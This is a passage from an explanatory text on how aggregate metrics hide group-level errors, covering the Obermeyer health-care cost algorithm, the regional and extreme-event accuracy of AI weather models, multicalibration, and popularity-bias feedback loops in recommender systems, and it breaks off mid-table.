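For numerical forecasts, bias means the average of forecast minus outcome, not prejudice. A forecast that is 2 degrees too warm at every coastal station and 2 degrees too cold at the same number of inland stations has a bias of zero. The root mean square error (RMSE) prevents this cancelling by squaring the errors before averaging them and then taking the square root, which gives 2 degrees here. But it is still an aggregate metric, and errors of 4 degrees at a quarter of the stations and none elsewhere would also give an RMSE of 2 degrees.

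A single probability forecast is hard to check, because an event with a 20% risk either happens or doesn't. Forecasters therefore check calibration, which means that the event should happen in about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk. A common measure of calibration error sorts cases into bands of similar predicted probability and finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. If a band contains two groups with opposite errors, those errors cancel in the band's averages and don't show up in the gap.

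### Two groups, one forecast

Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone.

| | People | Predicted cases | Actual cases | Error in predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | +10 points |
| Group B | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | −10 points |
| Together | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 10 percentage points in each group. If a clinic offers treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, nobody in group B gets it, although everyone there should.

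A reliability diagram plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. With both groups combined, this model has one point on the diagonal, at 20% predicted and 20% observed. When the groups are plotted separately, group A's point is 10 percentage points below the diagonal and group B's is 10 above it. The groups have to be large enough for these gaps to stand out, because chance alone can move the observed frequency by 8 percentage points in a group of 100 people and by about 2.5 in a group of 1,000.

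The problem barely affects overall accuracy scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is 0.16 for this model and would be 0.15 for a model that gave each group its true rate. This model would fail other tests, because it gives everyone the same score and so has an AUC of 0.5. But a model that ranks people well can have the same fault, with errors that cancel out at every level of risk.

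### Accurate about costs, wrong about illness

Checking calibration by group works only if the check uses the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) described a widely used health-care algorithm for which the outcome in the check was not the one that mattered. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

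American health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

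The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

However, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia across the range of scores.

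The difference arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions but cost only 12% more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, historically rooted distrust of the health system, and obstacles such as transport and childcare.

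No check against costs could have revealed this. At a given score, expected cost was nearly the same in both groups, so a reliability diagram for costs would have shown two similar lines. More data or a better cost model would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of costs would give a low score to a sick patient who receives little care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that the model would have passed ordinary validation. To find the problem, someone had to compare the scores with a second outcome that the algorithm did not predict.

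The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the outcome to be predicted. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
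| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the model predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected, and it still selected most of the high-cost patients it had selected before.

The paper's most quoted result comes from a simulation that removed the gap in illness, which raised the share of Black patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This overstates what a practical repair would achieve, and the 26.7% in the table is a better guide. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, but it never brought in the sicker white patients who were also below it. It also used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

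Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused most of the gap, but weaker evidence of how much patients would benefit, because the experiment measured success by health, which was also part of the new outcome. Patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than either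 figure.

### Which regions get better weather forecasts?

Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so it should be easy to compare accuracy across groups. AI weather models usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. Training typically minimises an error averaged over the whole globe.

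Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, broke down six AI models' forecasts for 2020 by territory, region, national income, and land or water. They calculated the RMSE for each category and compared the highest with the lowest. These are the differences for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, in forecasting temperature roughly 1.5 kilometres up:

| Breakdown | Three days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
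| 231 countries and territories | 1.07 °C | 4.51 °C |
| 23 world regions | 0.56 °C | 4.08 °C |
| 4 income levels | 0.21 °C | 2.06 °C |
| Land and water | 0.11 °C | 0.12 °C |

At 12 hours, four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income countries. Surprisingly, from two days ahead, all six had larger errors in richer countries, and the gap kept growing. Masi and Balestriero call this a bias against high-income countries, but geography may explain much of it. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperatures are harder to forecast because they swing more from day to day than in the tropics. Differences in RMSE can't distinguish between weather that is harder to predict and a model that is worse in those places. They also don't measure overall accuracy, since a model that was equally bad everywhere would have no gap.

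A fairer comparison is between AI forecasts and the physics-based forecasts people already had. Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, count the grid points where the forecast improves and call the result fair if improvement is equally likely in each group. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) reports that, by this approach, the gains from ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, were larger in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Forecasts were already unequal before AI, and the same paper reports that seven-day forecasts in rich countries are better than one-day forecasts in poor ones. ECMWF's *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* examines Olivetti and Messori's question because regional averages "can sometimes hide" such differences.

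The answer also depends on which version of a forecast people receive. Weather services usually correct a model's raw output statistically before publishing it. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based system at weather stations. The raw physics forecasts were better in all three world regions. After correction, AIFS was better in the tropics, but the physics model was still better at more stations in the northern middle and high latitudes for the first four days. At more than 70% of stations, the corrected forecasts did not differ significantly, so the choice of model matters less there than the correction.

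Many of these comparisons treat ERA5 as the truth, a weakness they share with the hospital's cost data. Where there are few weather stations, ERA5 relies more on its own physics model and may be wrong. A test against ERA5 then misses any errors the AI model learned from it, as with the mislabelled X-rays. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared seven AI models with measurements from the Indian Meteorological Department and found substantially larger errors in temperature and wind than a comparison with ERA5 had shown. The gap grew as the models forecast further ahead.

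Rainfall in Africa is an even harder case. ERA5 has known errors there, and current global AI models use a grid of about 25 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent the storms that bring much of the rain. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) concludes that global evaluation alone cannot show how useful the models are in Africa, and compares their forecasts with three independent rainfall records.

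### Record-breaking heat

A group can also be a set of rare events. The 2025 version of AIFS predicted rain better than ECMWF's physics model by an overall score in all three world regions. Yet *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that the new version predicted far too few days with more than 10 millimetres of rain.

The largest study of this kind is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026). They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at every point on a global grid, then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. These are counts of grid points and times, so one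 heatwave can contribute thousands. Heat records still made up only about 0.09% of the temperatures in the test, too few to affect an overall score much.

The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. For surface temperature overall, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). For record temperatures, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days of the forecast. The AI forecasts were too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold. These errors have opposite signs, and overall bias was small. The more a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest temperature in the training data.

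Critics soon questioned how far the result applied. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, called the tested models an "older generation" in an article by Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer AI models estimate the probability of each outcome by producing dozens of possible forecasts.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected to the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The AI models in the earlier study were trained to minimise squared error and gave a single forecast. The forecast that minimises this error on average is the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40 degrees and a 70% chance of 34, that mean is 35.8. If the old record is 38, the model will not forecast a new one, even though there is a 30% chance of it. HRES simulates one possible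 course of the weather, so it can forecast 40.

They therefore compared two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's set of 50 physics forecasts for 2022. They also included a version of the physics forecasts that they had corrected statistically. The results for heat records were:

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
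|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The middle column measures calibration for records, with 1 as the ideal value. Records happened 48% more often than the raw physics forecasts implied, while both AI models came close to 1. The corrected physics forecasts are the clearest example of a forecast that is right on average and wrong for a group. They were well calibrated for temperature overall but predicted about 39% too many records (1/0.72). Wessel and colleagues suggest that the bell-shaped curve used for the correction gave too much probability to extreme heat.

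The AI advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for extreme heat by 31% to 32% in Asia. It improved the score by 9% to 12% for records in Australia and the southern middle latitudes, where WeatherGen improved it by only 1% to 2%. A single year's heatwaves can strongly affect such regional figures.

The choice of reference data mattered even more. The main results used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, which the two AI models had also trained on. This analysis contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the forecasts were compared with ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the raw physics forecasts had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations,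 with improvements of 7% to 19%. But half of the records at those stations were still hotter than anything in the AI forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics forecasts. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a whole grid square cannot match every thermometer in it.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of forecast. The objection about averages explains why the older models underestimated records, but it less clearly explains another of Zhang and colleagues' results. When they raised and lowered each model's forecasts in steps, which should partly make up for muted extremes, HRES still had fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. They also expected newer AI models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather. The evidence on heat in 2022 goes against that expectation, but Wessel and colleagues did not test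 cold or wind.

### Correcting many groups at once

In the example with groups A and B, a developer who knows the groups can easily fix the forecasts by subtracting 10 points from everyone in A and adding 10 points to everyone in B. This is harder with many overlapping groups, because correcting the forecasts for one group changes the forecasts for others. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, studied a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group in a chosen collection.

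Let C be the collection of groups and α the tolerance, say 2 percentage points. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every predicted probability v,

|average true probability among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α

The definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group, since a handful of people with an unusual score do not give a reliable average. A developer can reach this standard by repeating a simple correction:

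1. Divide each group into bands of people with similar predictions.
2. Find a band, among those with enough people, where the observed frequency differs from the average prediction by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions of everyone in that band by the difference.
4. Sort people into bands again and repeat until no such band remains.

Suppose that half of each group in the earlier example is under 60, and that risk is higher among older people. The last column shows the average squared distance between the predictions and the true rates, in squared percentage points:

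| | A, under 60 | A, 60 and over | B, under 60 | B, 60 and over | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | – |
| Original prediction | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 125 |
| After correcting A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 75 |
| After correcting B | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 25 |
| After correcting the under-60s | 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 12.5 |
| After correcting the over-60s | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 0 |

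After the second correction, the model is calibrated in both A and B, but its predictions are 5 points too high for younger people and 5 points too low for older people. A developer who checked only A and B would have made no further corrections.

The last column also shows why the procedure ends. Each correction lowers the squared distance by the band's share of the population times the square of the gap. Correcting A, which is half the population and has a gap of 10 points, lowers it by 50. The distance can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. If every corrected band holds at least a share β of the population, the procedure makes at most 1/(βα²) corrections, with the tolerance α written as a fraction. For bands of at least 1% and a tolerance of 5 points, this limit is 40,000, which is very loose. The example needed six corrections, counting each age group's two bands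 separately.

Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues found that it can be achieved with little loss of usefulness. They also showed that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated model only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

In practice a developer has to estimate each band's true rate from labelled cases, and this is where the expense lies. To have a 95% chance that the estimates for m bands are all within ε of the truth, a standard statistical bound requires

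n = ln(2m/0.05)/(2ε²)

cases in each band. With 100 groups, ten bands each and a margin of 2 points, n is about 13,200. If the smallest band holds 1% of the population, the developer needs about 1.3 million labelled cases in all. Checking more groups adds surprisingly little. A thousand times as many groups would raise n by only 65%, provided the smallest band stayed the same size. As in the accuracy tests, halving the margin quadruples n. Real procedures need more data than this, because each correction creates new bands, and repeated checks on the same cases can end up fitting chance patterns.

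Meta uses a version of the method in hundreds of production models. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithm in *MCGrad*. It does not require developers to list the groups in advance. They report that it often improves other measures of performance, and that earlier multicalibration methods had found little use in industry. This adoption is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show how much users in badly served groups gained.

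Multicalibration may often improve only slightly on ordinary training. Every correction in the procedure above also reduces squared error. A flexible model trained to minimise squared error should therefore learn most of the large corrections by itself, if it has plenty of data and can tell the groups apart. Multicalibration helps more when the original model is too simple to capture the groups, or when its developers trained it for something other than accurate probabilities. It would have done almost nothing for the health-care algorithm, whose cost predictions were already close to calibrated for both races.

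### Why error rates can still differ

Calibration within groups also conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a model should make errors equally often in each group. Suppose a yes-or-no test flags 60% of the people who will fall ill in both A and B, and 60% of its flags are correct in both. In A, 100 of 1,000 people will fall ill. The test flags 60 of them and 40 healthy people, so 4.4% of the 900 healthy people get a false alarm. In B, 300 of 1,000 will fall ill. The test flags 180 of them and 120 healthy people, so 17.1% of the 700 healthy people get a false alarm, almost four times the rate in A. This conflict became a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated. Two research teams then proved that both conditions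 can hold only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal underlying rates, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain. A developer who equalises the error rates must usually accept that the same score will correspond to a different risk in each group.

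## How does a recommender system reinforce the bias in its own data?

A recommender system helps produce the data it learns from, unlike the health-care algorithm and the weather models in the last section, which had little part in producing theirs. Users can click only on what the system shows them, and the next version learns from those clicks. This feedback loop can raise a model's measured accuracy while its estimate of what users like gets worse.

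### Two equally liked items

Suppose users like items A and B equally, but A happens to have 60 of the first 100 clicks. A system that always shows the item with more clicks will now show only A. All later clicks then go to A:

| | At the start | After 50 more clicks | After 300 more clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on A | 60 | 110 | 360 |
| Clicks on B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A's share of all clicks | 60% | 73% | 90% |
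| Users' real preference for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of predicting "A" for the newest clicks | 60% | 100% | 100% |

After 50 more clicks, A's share of clicks overstates its appeal by 23 points, up from 10. A team that tests the model on recent clicks sees only that its accuracy has risen from 60% to 100%. OpenAI had a similar problem when it used user ratings both to help train GPT-4o and to judge it.

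A's early lead may be luck. If ten people choose between two equally liked items, there is a 75% chance that one item gets at least six of the clicks. An item can also lead because it is better, and then the loop does some good by showing it to more people, but the click counts look the same in both cases.

Whether the bias grows, and how fast, depends on the rule for choosing what to show. If the system showed A and B equally often, A's share would fall to about 57% after 50 more clicks and keep moving towards 50%. If it showed each item in proportion to its past clicks, A's share would stay at 60% on average, so the system would preserve A's accidental lead without enlarging it. Users can also make the data more lopsided over time because they tend to behave like the majority, according to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field.

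*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for the growth in popularity bias. Suppose a log holds D clicks, and recommended items are on average θ more popular than the items in the log. If users then click on K recommendations, the average popularity of the items in the log rises by Kθ/(D + K). With 1,000 old clicks, 100 new ones and a θ of 20, the rise is about 1.8. The average rises again at every retraining as long as θ stays positive, which the researchers assume but do not prove.

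### Popularity, narrowing and unequal service

Popularity bias occurs across the whole catalogue when popular items get a larger share of recommendations than users' preferences warrant. Narrowing occurs when one person's choices become less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how the two can move in opposite directions. Four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B instead, each person's consumption becomes twice as varied, but the group consumes half as many different items.

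A recommender can also serve some people worse than others. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, divided users of film, music and anime services into equal groups by their interest in popular items. He measured how far the system's predicted ratings were from users' real ones. He also calculated popularity lift, which is

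(average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in users' profiles) / average popularity of items in users' profiles

For films, one standard algorithm gave these results:

| Users' interest in popular films | Average error, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Popularity lift |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The films recommended to the low-interest group were 64% more popular than the ones those users had chosen. Part of the difference in this lift between groups comes from how Kowald formed them, since recommending the same list to everyone would still produce a higher lift for people who watch obscure films. The comparison of errors doesn't have this problem. Errors were largest for the low-interest group in all three datasets and with both algorithms he tested, although the differences were small for films.

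In music, however, lift was higher in the other two groups. Kowald attributes this to repeated listening, which the measure ignores. His data describe a single moment, so they show unequal service but not whether a feedback loop caused or worsened it.

### What the early simulations assumed

Researchers outside the large platforms can rarely watch a live system retrain for months, so most study feedback loops by simulation. The results depend heavily on how the simulated users behave.

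Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item based on an imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and the item's place in the recommended list. The researchers compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one that used every user's true preferences.

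When a recommender system was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the effect faded. When the system was retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more alike without making the users any better off. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to those of the user most similar to them.

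Mansoury and colleagues started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. They ran 20 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining with three algorithms. Over the rounds, the algorithms recommended steadily more popular films and a smaller share of the catalogue across all users. Women had supplied only a quarter of the original ratings. Their recorded profiles changed more than men's did, and moved towards the average of the original, mostly male data.

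In this simulation, however, users chose from the list based only on each film's position and never found films anywhere else, so it is unsurprising that their profiles drifted towards whatever the system recommended. The researchers point out that the drift is in the system's record of people's tastes, and that the tastes themselves may not have changed.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a loop in which recommendations do change people's tastes. In their simulation, clicking on some items raises a user's interest in them by a fixed amount, and ignoring them lowers it. For other items, the effects are reversed. They proved that under rules like this, a user's interest in any item the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme.

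They then compared five systems. The selection narrowed fastest under a system that knew which interests would grow most quickly, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. It narrowed more slowly under bandit algorithms, which divide their recommendations between items that have done well and items they know little about, and slowest under random recommendations. A more accurate model can therefore make narrowing worse. Random exploration usually slows narrowing, but it can also speed it up by finding the items whose appeal grows fastest. A steady supply of new items can prevent extreme interests if the system shows each item only a limited number of times.

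The proof assumes that a user's interest in an item tends to rise further when it is high and fall further when it is low. If people instead get bored with what they see often, their interest won't necessarily become extreme.

### Two simulated years of shopping and music

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulation. It starts from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The shoppers choose among 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories such as coffee, and the listeners choose among 9,254 artists.

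The researchers trained eight recommender systems on the first months of real data and ran each one separately for 24 simulated months. Each day, a simulated user makes as many choices as the real person made. The adoption rate, which the researchers set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, is the probability that a choice comes from the system's 20 recommendations. Otherwise the user picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are random items the user has never tried. The system retrains at the end of every month.

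They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of it goes to one item out of many. They calculated it for each person and for the whole population.

At the end of the two years, demand for Amazon products was generally more concentrated at higher adoption rates. With a system called SpectralCF, the population's coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Under that system, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. With three of the eight systems, the overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

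The effects on music were much milder, and the overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, brought new listeners to little-known artists. The effects therefore depend heavily on the algorithm and the kind of product.

The results for individuals are harder to interpret. Most of the same researchers had published an earlier simulation of Amazon purchases. In it, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. The 2026 study also found that individuals' consumption was usually more even at high adoption rates, especially for music. But it found that consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate. Invented Gini coefficients show how both can be true:

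| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In month 24, consumption is more even among people who rely more on recommendations than among those who rely on them less (0.50 against 0.60), but it has become less even in both groups since month 1.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory". I think that goes too far, because comparing adoption rates in the same month is the better test of what recommendations do. The decline over time occurred at every rate, including zero, where the simulated users ignore the recommender completely. Habit may explain much of the decline, since simulated users who choose for themselves draw largely on their own favourites.

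The Gini coefficient is also an awkward measure of one person's diversity, because it covers only the items the person has already consumed. Someone who has bought two products five times each has a coefficient of 0. If that person tries three new products once each, the coefficient rises to 0.37, which looks like a loss of diversity. The evidence that demand is becoming more concentrated across all Amazon shoppers is stronger, because the pattern appears both over time and in comparisons of adoption rates.

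### What developers have tried

Developers have proposed many remedies but have rarely tested them through repeated retraining. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy either in a simulation with retraining or on live users. All but two of the 24 concerned recommender systems.

In 17 of the 24 studies, the researchers changed how the model learns, for example by giving some clicks more weight than others or by rewarding exploration. They adjusted the finished recommendations in three studies, changed the training data in two, and added a new component to the system in the other two.

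It is difficult to tell from these studies which remedies work. Thirteen measured only performance, four measured only fairness and seven measured both. The most common performance measures included click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click. In the example of A and B, the click-through rate would stay the same as the bias grew, because users like both items equally. A remedy that gave B a fair chance would not raise the rate. Of the seven studies that relied entirely on live tests, six measured only performance.

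Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a remedy reduced bias at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. They found no widely used simulator for comparing methods.

### Tests on real platforms

Experiments with real users only partly agree with the simulations, and most were not designed to detect a loop.

In spring 2019, Spotify suggested podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one there. One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had chosen based mainly on their music listening. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same sex, age group and country. Holtz and colleagues found that the personalised suggestions increased podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual listening was 11.5% less varied across categories in the personalised group, and the differences between listeners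 were 6% greater.

The personalised suggestions also changed who played a podcast at all, so the 11.5% figure may partly reflect a different mix of listeners. But variety also fell in a separate estimate for people who would have listened whichever group they were in.

Spotify's listeners came to differ more from one another, while the simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study became more alike. These findings may be compatible, because Spotify's comparison group saw the most popular podcasts, and recommending by popularity also made Chaney's users most alike overall. Replacing a popularity list with personal suggestions should therefore make people's choices more different in both studies. The loss of variety in individual listening is harder to reconcile with the Amazon and Last.fm simulation, in which people who relied more on recommendations usually spread their consumption more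 evenly. However, Spotify's measure used 13 broad categories, and the simulation used much finer ones.

Results from other field experiments also differ. Holtz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left diversity unchanged or slightly higher for individual customers but reduced it across customers, the reverse of the Spotify result.

The Spotify experiment could not show a loop developing, because it lasted two weeks and the suggestions did not change in response to what people played. But people with personalised suggestions also played 10% more podcasts that they had reached from other parts of the app, such as search. Bias could therefore spread through search data, since a team that treats searches as a record of unprompted taste would be training partly on the recommender's influence.

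During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises the results. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the amount of uncivil content they saw on Facebook fell. The usual ranking had therefore been reducing users' exposure to some untrustworthy content, so it did not amplify every kind of harmful content.

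Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the page for a podcast with one of the researchers, adds that the change of feed did not alter political attitudes, and neither did related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. The data covered September to December 2020, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. A system could retrain many times in that period, but the experiment can't show whether the bias had been growing, because it switched off ranking for people whose feeds ranking had already shaped.

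The best evidence of a working feedback loop comes from a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

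Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because those users rarely saw it, they rarely clicked on it, so the system had little data that could reveal the mistake. Their responses to the clips supplied that data, and the system then recommended more content of the same kind. The same could happen with item B in the earlier example if someone forced the system to show it.

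The size of the effect calls for some caution. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Suppose the 2.18% is an average over the whole treatment group, as the paper's main method suggests, and all of it came from the additional 16% who received a clip. Each of them would then have increased their use by about 13% of an average user's total, which is a lot for one video that typically lasted less than 30 seconds. The increase would be smaller relative to their own usual use if people who watch at night are already heavy users.

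Because the platform assigned users at random, the study is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but weaker evidence that retraining made the increase last. Some users may have developed a new interest or started going to bed later, and the system would have adapted to those changes too. The researchers tracked users for about two months, which was long enough to see the system respond to one disturbance but too short to test whether demand becomes more concentrated over years.

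### Measuring what users would choose

A standard test on held-out clicks can't separate what users like from what the recommender showed them, because the same recommender influenced both the training clicks and the test clicks. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour systems similar to the one that collected the data. MovieLens, for example, recommends films by comparing users' past ratings, so tests on its public data may overstate the performance of other systems that work the same way. Many researchers use those data, including Mansoury and colleagues and Kowald.

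Randomised exposure deals with this by sometimes showing items regardless of their past clicks. Suppose a system shows item A on a random 95% of 10,000 visits and item B on the other 5%, and users click on either item 10% of the time. A gets 950 clicks from 9,500 displays, and B gets 50 clicks from 500 displays. A has 19 times as many clicks, but dividing clicks by displays gives 10% for both, which shows that users like them equally.

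When B really is worse, showing it at random gives users worse recommendations. Bandit algorithms reduce this problem by focusing exploration on promising items. But exploration produces relatively little data. The textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that developers can add ordinary click logs, which are more plentiful but bring back the bias of the system that produced them.

A team can measure the loop's cumulative effect with a long-term holdout group. It randomly selects a small share of users, say 1%, and for several months gives them recommendations that do not depend on anyone's clicks. It then shows the holdout group and a sample of other users the same random selection of items and compares their choices. If the holdout's recommendations came from a model trained on everybody's clicks, the loop would affect both groups and the comparison would miss much of the effect.

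Even a well-separated holdout has weaknesses. Its members still hear about popular items from friends who use the normal system, which makes the measured effect too small. Some may leave because their recommendations are worse, and the people who stay may not be typical.

A team can also correct ordinary logs by inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to clicks on items that the system rarely showed. For this, the system must record the probability with which it displayed each item. The estimated click rate for B, if the system had shown it on every visit, is

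estimate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ/pᵢ

Here n is the total number of visits, and the sum covers the visits on which the system displayed B. For each of these, cᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the system would display B on that visit. In the example, B's 50 clicks count as 50/0.05 = 1,000, and A's 950 clicks count as 950/0.95 = 1,000. Dividing by 10,000 visits gives a click rate of 10% for both A and B.

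The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. If the true click rate is μ and the display probability is always p, its standard error is √((μ/p − μ²)/n). For a true click rate of 10% and 10,000 visits, this gives:

| Probability of display | Expected displays | Weight of each click | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
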